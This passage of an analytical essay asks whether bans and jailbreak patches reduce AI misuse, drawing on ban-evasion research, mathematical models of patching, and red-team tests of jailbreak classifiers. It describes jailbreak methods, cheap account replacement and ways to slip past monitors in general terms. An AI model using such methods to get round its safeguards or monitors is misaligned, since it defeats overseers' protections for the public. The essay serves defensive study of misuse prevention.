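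Weaker checks can exclude people too. Wikipedia doesn't ask editors for identity documents, so its administrators often block internet connections instead. Ryan McGrady analysed 20 million blocks on the English Wikipedia and explains on Techdirt that blocks have risen sharply because administrators use bots to block proxies, which hide a user's real connection, before anyone misuses them. These blocks also stop honest editors who use proxies for privacy. Automatic blocking is hard to give up because the number of administrators has fallen from almost 1,800 in 2011 to just over 800.

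Verification checks can sometimes spare honest users from bans. Google is extending text-message verification to prevent automated account bans (Dent, 2026, *Google is expanding SMS verification to prevent automated account bans*). Verifying a phone number is less trouble for the owner of a suspicious account than losing the account, but a ban evader can pass the same check for 10 cents.

Even a strict identity check confirms who is using an account only at the time of the check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes shops that openly sell accounts whose owners have passed one, including TikTok accounts verified under China's real-name rules. One shop charges between £5 and €300 for trusted Google advertising accounts. Age checks have a similar weakness. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) found that 8 of 15 companies that verify age for European adult websites let users keep a reusable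 proof of age in an account, which they could share or sell.

A service can make verified accounts harder to resell by repeating the verification, but honest users then have to repeat it too. Without repeat checks, a banned user can return for the lowest price anyone will accept for a verified account, and the operators of the fraudulent account networks that AI companies have reported can buy them in bulk.

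## What the ban research predicts for jailbreak patches, and what the comparison assumes

The people in the ban research range from Wikipedia vandals to drug dealers, but a few patterns recur often enough to support predictions about AI misuse. In the list below, "block" means either an account ban or a patch.

1. Most casual misusers will stop after a block, and most committed ones will not. About 87% of casual users left Kiwi Farms, but only half of the core did. On Wikipedia, ban evaders had typically been active far longer before their ban than other banned users. To test this, a provider would sort blocked users by how often they had broken the rules, then check how many in each group were still getting forbidden help a month later, from any model. Checking only its own service could mislead, because the worst users may simply have moved. In the data of Cima and colleagues, those who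 left Reddit tended to be the more toxic ones. Past violations are also an imperfect measure of commitment, because a careful criminal may send very few suspicious requests.

2. More people will move when a good substitute is close at hand. By the estimate of Monti and colleagues, a far larger share of the forum banned in 2018 moved to Voat than of the one banned in 2015, when Voat was still tiny. Users can also prepare a substitute in advance. According to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, the moderators of r/The_Donald built their backup site in 2019, after Reddit hid the forum from search, and advertised it in pinned posts long before they needed it. An AI user who gets a temporary suspension similarly has time to download an open-weight model. If this prediction is right, blocked users should leave for other models more often after someone releases a stronger open-weight model, even if the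 provider enforces its rules exactly as before.

3. A block on one account or one prompt will last only as long as a replacement is expensive or hard to find. Many seized booters, for example, were back within a day or two under a slightly different web address. For AI, banned users should take longer to return where new accounts cost more, and a patch for one wording should fail sooner than one that forces people to find a new weakness. AI companies may have an advantage over Wikipedia here. Niverthi and colleagues point out that evasion may be easy to detect on sites such as eBay, which collect bank details, and paying customers of an AI company also have to give it payment details.

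4. Fewer people will move when several providers act together. The evidence for this is the weakest of the five. Mitts found that extremist groups face more bans when platforms adopt similar rules. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) calls for coordination across platforms, but it measured only Parler, where toxicity fell after the site tightened its rules. On the other side, Kiwi Farms recovered after a whole series of companies had dropped it. Companies such as Cloudflare and the domain seller Namecheap helped police with the booter seizures of December 2022, which Vu and colleagues studied, and attacks still recovered within weeks. A website can usually take on new users quickly, so one provider that refuses to join may be enough to absorb everyone the others block. The test is whether a block that several providers introduce at once sends fewer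 users elsewhere than the same block by one provider. The difference should be largest when no equally good model is left out.

5. The people who persist will do more harm per head than the group did before the block. This mostly follows from prediction 1, because the average rises when casual users quit. Whether a block makes individuals worse is a separate question. In the data of Monti and colleagues, the toxic share of messages rose by 10.3 percentage points among QAnon followers who left Reddit for Voat and by 7.5 among those who used both. For r/fatpeoplehate, the rise was larger among those who used both, so being cut off completely doesn't consistently make people nastier. A provider would need to compare the same people's requests before and after a block, as well as the averages.

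### How AI misuse differs from abusive speech

These predictions carry over only if AI misuse resembles abusive speech in the ways that matter. The biggest difference is probably the audience, since someone who uses a chatbot to write malware doesn't need any followers. Much of the measured benefit of bans comes from banned people losing their audience, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found for influencers and Ali and colleagues found for former Twitter users on Gab. Jeremy Blackburn, who worked on the Gab study, says in a Binghamton University article, though, that the hardcore followers, who may be the most worrying, are also the most likely to move with a banned person.

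The invented figures from the first section show how much this matters. In that example, 15% of banned users return, and another 25% move elsewhere and become 50% more active. If they are influencers, each post might do only a tenth as much harm as before because so few people see it. The share of harm that remains is then 0.15 + 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.1, or about 0.19. If they are malware authors who find an equally good model, each act does as much harm as before, and the share is 0.15 + 0.25 × 1.5 × 1, or about 0.53. Blocks on AI misuse therefore look less effective than the ban research suggests. Propaganda is an exception, because it needs readers wherever it was written, and a social platform can still remove it.

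Jailbreaks are also much easier to copy than communities. Members of a banned forum have to agree on a new home and persuade each other to move, but a jailbreak may be just a paragraph of text. If someone spends 200 hours finding one and 1,000 people use it, the search took an average of 12 minutes per user. A replacement that is hard to discover can therefore take almost no effort for most of the people who use it, which undermines the protection in prediction 3.

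But publishing a jailbreak also alerts the developer. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper even buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might pay. One patch can then disable a jailbreak for everyone who copied it, so sharing a jailbreak gives it more users but probably means it stops working sooner.

How much harm those users do in the meantime depends on how long their projects take. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because each attempt to cause large-scale harm takes weeks or longer. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within a month would be in time. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it doesn't apply to harm that a person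 can do in an afternoon. On balance, easy copying makes patching look worse than the ban research suggests, especially for quick misuse and for jailbreaks that circulate privately.

One patch can affect many more people than one ban. If 500 customers use jailbreaks from one family, a good patch blocks those jailbreaks for all of them, and for customers the provider hasn't identified. Patching therefore looks better than the research on individual bans suggests, but it has less of an advantage over Reddit's closures of whole forums, which also affected thousands of people at once. A patch alone leaves those customers with working accounts they can use to look for another weakness, so a provider has reason to ban them as well. Broad patches can also block innocent requests, as the filter for Fable 5 did.

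Blocks also have an advantage over bans because the substitute may not work as well. An insult is just as offensive on Gab as it was on Twitter, even if fewer people read it, but a weaker AI model may give wrong instructions or write code that doesn't run. If the malware authors in the example move to a model that succeeds a fifth as often, the remaining share of harm falls from about 0.53 to about 0.23. If the new model can't do their task at all, the share falls to 0.15. This advantage applies only to difficult tasks, since older models can already write a convincing scam email, and it lasts only until freely available models catch up.

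A downloaded model, however, is a more permanent refuge than any website. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats open-weight release as a special case for this reason. The closest parallel in the ban research is Kiwi Farms, whose owner had his own copy of the forum but still needed other companies to connect visitors to it. A downloaded model can run on a computer with no internet connection, and nobody can shut it down and make its users move again, as Voat's users had to when that site closed.

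Websites that host models for download can still make them harder to find. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4Chan, a model trained on posts from the far-right message board 4chan, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) describes how the site blocked further downloads because it couldn't find a way to restrict the model to researchers. The block could not affect any copies people had already saved. Blocks therefore look less effective for open-weight models than the ban research suggests, and the problem grows with each more capable release.

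The net effect of these differences depends on the task. For simple misuse such as scam messages, the offender has no audience to lose and a free model is good enough, so the ban research probably overstates how much a block achieves. For the most demanding tasks, a block could work better than most social media bans while the alternatives remain too weak.

### Borrowing from content moderation

Several writers think AI companies should learn from social media, but their lessons are mostly about how to run a safety programme. Gahntz, a policy researcher at Mozilla, suggests that companies could report how often they reject prompts and why. Carozza and Nossel (2025) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that AI companies' content rules are too thin. Meta's policy for its AI is just over three pages long, compared with roughly 80 pages of standards for its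 social networks. They also want users to be able to challenge an AI's output and reach a human in cases of severe harm. They recommend outside oversight too, which is unsurprising because both are members of the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

Drawing on experience at TikTok and elsewhere, Vykhrest (2025) argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that adding safety after a launch costs far more than designing it in, but gives no measurements. A more specific lesson concerns cooperation. Social media companies had no formal way to share information about terrorist material until they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, after years of Islamic State propaganda. Its members share hashes, short codes that let one company recognise a file another has already identified. Hashes would be much less useful against jailbreaks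 because a user can reword the text, so AI companies would have to share enough varied examples to train a defence against a whole family of jailbreaks.

None of these writers discusses the research on where banned users went. Their advice about transparency or appeals could be sound even if all five predictions were wrong, and it is weak evidence about whether banning misusers reduces harm.

Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI team, describes an important moderation skill, detecting abuse from how accounts behave, that doesn't transfer well to AI. Social media companies first searched for forbidden words and images, but users misspelled slurs or hid text inside pictures. Moderators had more success tracking behaviour, such as how quickly a group of accounts reshared the same post. Most conversations with an AI involve one person and one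 model, so there is no resharing to measure. AI companies can still look for groups of accounts that act together, but they have to rely much more on the content of each conversation.

That may be less of a handicap than it was for social media, because language models have made it easier to classify content. An AI provider can also refuse a request before the harmful material exists, while a social platform usually has to find it after someone has made it. Forum AI would put most of the effort into training models to respond well and treat output filters as a last resort. The company sells evaluations of how models respond, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the point is reasonable, because a model that gives less harmful help leaves fewer users to ban.

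### Banning users or removing the capability

Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* goes further, arguing that punishing individual users can miss the main cause of harm. Grok, the AI model built into X, produced sexualised fake images of real people, including children, when users asked for them. The company's own model made these images in response to trivial requests, whereas an ordinary social platform only hosts images that its users make. Deleting the images and banning the users leaves the model able to make more, so moderators have to deal with each new image separately.

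X responded by blocking certain prompts in some countries. Just Security argues that this is inadequate, because users can disguise their location and a person in Britain can be the victim of an image made abroad. It calls on X to apply its restrictions worldwide and on regulators to treat a dangerous capability as a product defect.

The ban research gives this argument some support. If most users are casual, removing an easy way to make the images should stop many of them, while banning them individually would take an enormous number of decisions. Grok is also connected to a large social network, so a user who switches to a separate image generator has to take an extra step to publish the result. But committed users could still switch, and Just Security doesn't discuss how many would.

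The argument is harder to apply to capabilities that have legitimate uses. Just Security suggests that regulators might treat models that can write malware in a similar way, and says that a legitimate use is a poor defence when the harm is severe, foreseeable and preventable with proportionate controls. But refusing to make nonconsensual sexual images of real people has little effect on honest users. Writing malware uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming and security testing, so removing that capability would harm honest users far more. For tasks like these, a provider may have to allow some users to do what it forbids others, and it then needs a way to identify and ban misusers.

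### Containing misuse while jailbreaks still work

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a provider could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models remain easy to jailbreak. For biological weapons, Greenblatt would remove the relevant biology from the main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to customers who show a passport. Several different automated monitors would check customers' questions and the model's replies. Experts would review the most suspicious cases, ban anyone who attempts misuse or a jailbreak, and report suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

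The monitors don't have to be very good if the project needs many requests. Suppose that each harmful request has a 5% chance of detection and a weapon requires 100 such requests. The chance of avoiding detection every time is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the provider would catch about 99.4% of these users before they finish. If more than 200 people tried, at least one would probably succeed. Greenblatt therefore proposes that the provider shut down the biology model or considerably strengthen its checks if more than three FBI investigations are open at once.

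This calculation depends on identity checks. A user who could return after every ban would be banned about five times while completing the 100 requests. At the average American price of 26 cents per phone verification, five replacement accounts would cost $1.30. The threat of prosecution might still deter them, but the bans would barely slow them down. Greenblatt accepts that bans may be ineffective against cybercriminals if the provider can't check identities on its main model. He thinks the provider could tolerate more failures there, and guesses that damage might stay below $100 million even with up to 100,000 harmful requests.

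The 99.4% figure also depends on detection on one request being independent of detection on the next. A jailbreak that gets past the monitors once may get past them every time. If one misuser in ten had such a jailbreak, the provider could never catch more than 90% of misusers, however many requests they sent. Greenblatt proposes using monitors that differ from each other and banning people before they can learn what works. Attackers could still practise on a copy of the system built from open-weight models, and he recommends that the provider's own testers try this.

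A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* objected that a more capable model might give dangerous help in a handful of answers. With ten requests instead of 100, the chance of catching the user falls to 40%, and with one it is 5%. Greenblatt agreed, but expected the problem to arise mostly after AI had already transformed the world. He thought narrower tools, such as models that design viruses, might need a human to screen every request. AI models have become far more capable since he wrote this, so the objection is now stronger. Clymer and colleagues, who develop a similar approach in more detail, also say such an approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

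Another commenter, who tested models for biological weapons risks, said the plan left out open-weight models, which were the hard part. Greenblatt then added a note that his approach doesn't help with them at all, and that developers would have to avoid releasing models that make such weapons substantially easier to build, at least until defences improved. The plan can therefore stop only people who can't get equivalent help from a downloaded model.

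Honest customers might also switch providers. One reader imagined a biology student working on vaccines who accidentally triggers the monitors and is temporarily banned. The student would then prefer a competitor with looser checks and might even pay more for it, which gives companies a reason to relax their own. The reader suggested that providers could reduce this effect by refunding subscriptions and paying prizes to users who expose new jailbreaks. Rules covering all providers would address the incentive more directly, because a company that tightened its checks would no longer lose customers to a laxer rival.

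## Mathematical models of repairing one failure at a time

A provider that patches every jailbreak it finds may eventually run out of jailbreaks to patch, or it may never catch up. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out mathematically when each happens. They also ask how much a provider should spend on finding and fixing weaknesses when attackers adapt to its defences. Their numbers are illustrative and don't come from real attacks, so the reliability of the results depends on the model's assumptions.

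### Closing a fixed set of attacks

The model starts with the set of all attacks that could work on a system. The defence covers some of them, and the rest are open. In each round, testers look for open attacks and engineers repair what the testers find. Each repair adds to the covered part of the set.

Majumdar and Chavan assume that testers always have at least some minimum chance, ε, of finding each open attack in the next round. Engineers repair whatever the testers find before the following round, and the repair works. Later updates never undo it. If there are N attacks, and T is the number of rounds until none is open, then

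**P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t**

The chance that at least one of the N attacks is still open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. Each attack survives a round with a chance of at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with a chance of at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one attack survives is at most the sum of their separate chances, which gives the formula. Since (1 − ε)^t shrinks towards zero as t grows, testers and engineers are certain to close every attack eventually.

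They may take a long time. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1/1,000, the bound after 5,000 rounds is 6.7, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.045.

Testers can favour some attacks over others and still find each one eventually. Their chance of finding a given attack can also decline over time, provided it doesn't decline too fast. Suppose they have a 1/2 chance of finding a particular jailbreak in the first month, 1/3 in the second if it is still open, 1/4 in the third, and so on. They will eventually find it, because the sum of these chances grows without limit. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that they never find it.

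### Repairing one prompt or a whole family

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and testers find one at random each round, possibly one that engineers have already fixed. If each repair closes only the attack found, closing all 1,000 takes about 7,485 rounds on average. When k attacks are open, each round has a k in 1,000 chance of finding one of them, so the average wait for the next useful find is 1,000/k rounds. Adding these waits from k = 1,000 down to k = 1 gives the total.

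Progress is fast at first and then very slow. After the first 1,000 finds, about 368 attacks are still open, because each has a 0.999^1,000, or roughly 37%, chance of never having been found. The last ten attacks take over 2,900 finds, almost 40% of the total.

Suppose the same 1,000 attacks form 20 families of 50, and finding any member lets engineers close the whole family. The same calculation with 20 in place of 1,000 gives about 72 finds, roughly a hundredth as many. This number doesn't depend on how many attacks are in each family. With 50,000 attacks per family, or a million in total, about 72 finds would still be enough, while closing the attacks one by one would take about 14.4 million.

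This is the main reason to patch causes instead of prompts, though only experiments can show how much of a family a real patch covers. Imperfect patches are less of a problem than they might seem. If a patch closes its family only half the time and otherwise does nothing, the average number of finds doubles from 72 to 144.

A rare family is a bigger problem. If one of the 20 families accounts for one find in 1,000, testers need an average of 1,000 finds to come across it, however good the patches are. They can find it sooner by looking for unusual attacks instead of repeating those that users try most often.

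### When new attacks keep appearing

In practice, the set of possible attacks grows. An attacker can fill an input with examples of a model complying with harmful requests only if the model accepts long inputs. A model that can read documents or use other software is open to attacks that are impossible against a simple chatbot.

Majumdar and Chavan prove a weaker result for a growing set of attacks. If each attack has some minimum chance of discovery once it becomes possible, engineers will eventually close it for good, but they may never have all attacks closed at once because new ones keep becoming possible. A provider could therefore fix every jailbreak that anyone finds and still be vulnerable to at least one at all times.

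Vassilev (2025), of the US standards agency NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. This doesn't contradict Majumdar and Chavan, who allow engineers to keep changing the guardrails. In their example of a growing set, the defence misses some prompts in every round, but which ones it misses keeps changing.

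Vassilev's proof establishes less than this conclusion suggests. It shows that guardrails cannot verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that could print a given prompt. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing that length. The proof also doesn't require guardrails to let harmless prompts through. It needs that requirement to show that guardrails must fail, because otherwise a filter could stop every harmful prompt by blocking all prompts.

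Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. People can disguise a harmful request as a poem, a role-play or a picture made of text characters, and nobody can test every wording. Even an input with a length limit can hold as much text as a shelf of books. NIST recommends that organizations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have, which doesn't require fixing every weakness.

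### How much defence deters an attacker

Majumdar and Chavan study this aim with a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. The provider first chooses how much to invest in finding weaknesses and in repairing those that attackers have started to exploit. The attacker then decides how hard to search. If the provider finds a weakness first, it closes the weakness before any harm occurs. Otherwise, the attacker profits until the provider repairs it.

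The attacker gives up when

**discovery rate × repair rate ≥ gain per month × search speed ÷ cost of effort**

The left side describes the provider, and the right side describes the attacker. The following example uses months instead of Majumdar and Chavan's abstract units of time to make it easier to follow. Suppose an attacker gains 4 for each month a weakness stays usable, and one unit of effort costs 1 and would find the weakness in a month on average. The right side is then 4 × 1 ÷ 1 = 4.

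If the provider takes an average of one month to find a weakness and one month to repair it after an attack, both its rates are 1 and their product is 1. The attacker does best with one unit of effort, which wins the race half the time and brings an average profit of 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1. If the provider doubles both rates, their product rises to 4. A successful attacker then has only half a month to profit and gains 2, and one unit of effort wins only a third of the time. That effort brings an average gain of 0.67 at a cost of 1, and no other amount of effort yields an average profit either.

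The table shows results for several combinations of rates, assuming the attacker responds in the most profitable way. The last column averages over all weaknesses, including those the attacker never exploits.

| Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance the attacker succeeds | Average months of exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.78 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 36% | 0.22 |
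| 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 |

Deterrence is always possible if the provider can buy unlimited discovery or repair, but it may not be worth the price. Suppose the provider loses 8 for each month of exploitation, an average of 4 per weakness at the original rates. Deterrence is its cheapest option if extra discovery costs no more than 1 per unit or extra repair no more than 0.25. If discovery costs 1 per unit, for example, the provider could spend 3 to raise its discovery rate from 1 to 4 and avoid the expected loss of 4. At somewhat higher prices, it does best to buy some protection and tolerate the remaining attacks. If discovery costs at least 2 per unit and repair at least 6, it does best to buy nothing.

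These thresholds depend on the provider's own loss, but the victims of AI misuse are mostly other people. If the provider bears only a tenth of the harm, deterrence is worthwhile for it only at a tenth of the price. It can therefore make commercial sense for a company to tolerate attacks that would be worth deterring if it counted everyone's losses. Liability or regulation could narrow this gap.

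Faster repair can shorten attacks without making them rarer. The chance of a successful attack depends on the product of the two rates. In the second and fourth rows of the table, that product is about 1.78 and the attacker succeeds 33% of the time, but faster repair cuts the average exploitation time from 0.33 months to 0.20. If repair becomes cheaper for a provider that pays for both discovery and repair but isn't deterring attacks, its best response is to buy more repair and less discovery, which keeps the product the same. If it sped up repair without cutting discovery, attacks would also become rarer, because success would be worth less to the attacker. The time saved matters most for harmful projects that take weeks or longer, like those in Clymer and colleagues' simulation.

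The game has only one attacker and one weakness, but a jailbreak that many people can copy is harder to deter. If an attacker can sell it to enough people that it is worth 100 times as much, the product of the two rates must also be 100 times as high. The provider in the example would need to raise both rates from 2 to 20, so that finding a weakness and repairing it each took about a day and a half. The game also leaves out displacement to other companies' models.

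### Where the assumptions are weakest

The mathematical model of repairs assumes that a system never becomes less safe, but further training can weaken an AI model's earlier safety training. Software has the same problem. ISRG, the non-profit behind the web security service Let's Encrypt, points out that any change to a program, even a fix, can introduce a new flaw.

A low failure rate is enough to stop progress. In the example with 1,000 separate attacks, suppose one old repair fails for every ten finds. The number of open attacks would stop falling at about 100, because only one find in ten would then be an attack that is still open, and engineers would close attacks only as fast as old ones reopen.

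Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of known attacks and testing every update against it. The collection would also include harmless requests that the system must answer, so that engineers can't pass the test by blocking everything. This would catch old attacks that start working again, but not variants that nobody has collected. Engineers would also need to test each attack repeatedly, because a model can respond differently each time. An attack that works on 5% of attempts has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, which would make it look fixed.

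An attacker also needs only one open attack, so patching only some attacks can offer very little protection. After the first 1,000 finds in the example, 37% of attacks are still open, and someone who tries ten at random has a 99% chance that at least one works. If testing continues until only ten of the 1,000 attacks are open, a random attacker needs about 100 attempts on average.

Account bans can make those attempts more expensive. With ten open attacks, a user banned after five attempts has about a 5% chance of success. Someone who keeps returning to make 100 attempts has a 63% chance. Those 100 attempts take 20 accounts, or about $5 in American phone verifications, so bans add much protection beyond patching only where accounts are harder to replace.

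Real attackers learn from published jailbreaks and can concentrate on unusual kinds that testers rarely try, so they will often need far fewer attempts than if they picked attacks at random. Providers also find some weaknesses through real misuse. Repairing these prevents the same misuse from recurring but can't undo the harm already done.

### Whether software runs out of flaws

Software developers have fixed security flaws one at a time for decades, and their records offer some evidence on whether the supply of flaws runs low. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. If so, repairs would barely reduce the number left for attackers to find.

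In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) looked for a decline in reports of security flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take security unusually seriously. They traced 140 flaws reported between 1998 and 2005 to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were present in the version released in May 1998, with 58 reports of these old flaws in the first half of the study period and 28 in the second. They estimated that people had found about 68% of all the flaws in the May 1998 version by the end of the period.

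The decline was slow, and it took at least 2.6 years for people to find half of the old flaws. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline could reflect less searching. Developers introduced the other 53 of the 140 flaws in later versions, while people were still finding the old ones.

Their data also don't fit the assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find. Under that assumption, steady searching would make reports decline exponentially, but exponential models did not fit. In the model that did fit, later repairs reduce the rate of new reports less than earlier ones, as would happen if people found the easy flaws first. The hardest flaws could then last much longer than the equal-chance example suggests.

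In a follow-up, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 263 flaws in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020. The number of known flaws per line of code fell in both programs, though newly written code was not reliably safer than older code. The most recent versions probably look better than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

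AI tools have since found many flaws that earlier searches missed. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in OpenBSD that was 27 years old, so it must have been in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws found with the same model. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, concludes optimistically that "the defects are finite" and that developers will soon be able to find them all.

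The recent history of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a reason for caution. On August 24, 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos could find no more flaws and that OpenAI's security tool listed none. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE ran its own tool and that, within days, curl's developers had confirmed six new flaws, all of low severity. Fort works for AISLE and is promoting its product, but curl's developers decided which flaws were real.

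Anthropic later found a high-severity flaw in curl, and its scanning service reported 45 more possible flaws on November 5 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). By November 14, Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* listed five of the 45 as confirmed and almost all the rest as ordinary bugs. The next week's issue reported eight new submissions, none of them a security flaw. An empty list thus shows only that one tool, used in one way, finds no more flaws. The confirmed flaws from AISLE were all minor, which suggests that serious ones are getting scarce in curl, though the high-severity flaw shows that some remained.

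Jailbreaks will probably be harder to exhaust than software flaws. Mozilla is optimistic because people design Firefox in separate parts so that they can reason about how it works, but nobody designs a language model's learned behaviour that way. The number of old flaws in OpenBSD could also fall because its code changed slowly. At least 61% of the lines in the final version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed in seven and a half years. AI companies often replace their models within a year, and each new model may bring back old weaknesses or introduce new ones. A provider can reuse its collection of known jailbreaks on the next model, but it has to recheck whether the repairs work.

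## Experiments on whether defences against known jailbreaks stop new ones

Repairing whole families of jailbreaks requires finding far fewer jailbreaks than repairing prompts one by one, but the models in the previous section rest on an assumption about how much of a family each repair covers. Researchers have measured this coverage for two kinds of defence: filters trained on jailbreaks that have already worked, and filters trained mainly on a description of what the AI must not help with, whatever trick the user tries.

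### Training a filter on variants of one jailbreak

By late 2024, attackers were breaking some new defences within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for jailbreaks that work and quickly block everything similar, instead of waiting for a perfect defence.

The researchers tested this on three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with six known jailbreak strategies. They gave the defence one or a few successful examples of each strategy. Another language model summarised how each example worked and wrote variants of it aimed at other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers then trained a filter to tell these variants from harmless requests. They also tried four other methods, such as having a model write rules that match suspicious text.

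Given one example of each strategy, the trained filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions, which it had not been trained on, by 93.6%. Out of every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have worked before, about 4 familiar ones and 64 altered ones still got through. The text-matching rules also did well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on altered ones than the filter did.

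The generated variants made the filter much more effective. When the researchers trained it on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over both kinds. With all the variants, about 1.3% succeeded.

Each altered attack was a new version of a strategy in the training data, although Peng and colleagues call these attacks "out-of-distribution". For instance, a filter trained on requests written in one code was tested on requests written in another. The researchers never left a whole strategy out of the training data to see whether the filter would stop it. Their results are good evidence that training on one example of a strategy can protect against most other versions of it, but almost no evidence about protection against new strategies.

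The researchers also chose the altered versions themselves, while a real attacker would keep changing a prompt until it worked. The method can't start until somebody notices a successful jailbreak, and the experiment assumed the developer could always recognise one afterwards. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid repair may not be enough when a single harmful reply could cause serious damage.

Later work has automated more of the process. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks both requests and replies. When the reply check catches a jailbreak that the request check missed, the system adds the prompt to a library of known attacks. Starting without a library, the system detected 3.3% of attacks at first and 80% after processing about 90 attack prompts.

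With a full library, the system detected 93–94% of attacks on three older models that the researchers had picked for their weak protection. It caught every prompt that used either of two well-known templates, but only 70–77% of prompts from a method that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. The library came from widely used collections of jailbreaks, so the system may have recognised some of the test attacks because the library already contained close copies.

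### Training on a description of forbidden content

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, developed at Anthropic. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of questions and answers for each category. Software then translates, rephrases and disguises them to add variety.

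Two classifiers learn from this material. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's reply as it appears and can stop it partway through. To cover a new danger, staff add it to the list and retrain the classifiers.

Some of the disguises imitate known jailbreaks, so past attacks still matter, but the classifiers mainly learn to recognise the forbidden content itself. Someone who invents an entirely new trick still has to get the model to write out the forbidden chemistry, and the second classifier may recognise that chemistry however the user asked. The method therefore has a chance against jailbreak families that nobody has seen before.

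Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. No jailbreak in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

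The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refuses so many requests is much harder to jailbreak, so the bounty is weak evidence about any system a company could sell.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of its training. The classifiers blocked over 95% of them, while the model's own safety training blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase too small to rule out chance. Running the classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%.

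This is a better test of new attacks than the one in *Rapid Response*, because some of the jailbreaks were entirely new. But the prompts came from a fixed list, and none could change in response to a refusal.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a system protected by these classifiers for a week. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

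Anthropic points out that the public test favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. The test therefore measured how long an unrepaired system lasts. Broad classifiers combined with rapid repairs might have lasted longer, but nobody tested that.

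### A cheaper successor

Further testing revealed two kinds of disguise that the classifiers often missed, because one classifier checked only the request and the other only the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the reply together with the request. They largely removed the weakness by changing the design rather than by adding examples of the new attacks to the training data.

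That classifier needed a lot of computing power, so they put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to the full classifier. This check adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of the work.

The table compares four versions. A "serious jailbreak" is one that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight weapons questions.

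| Version | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
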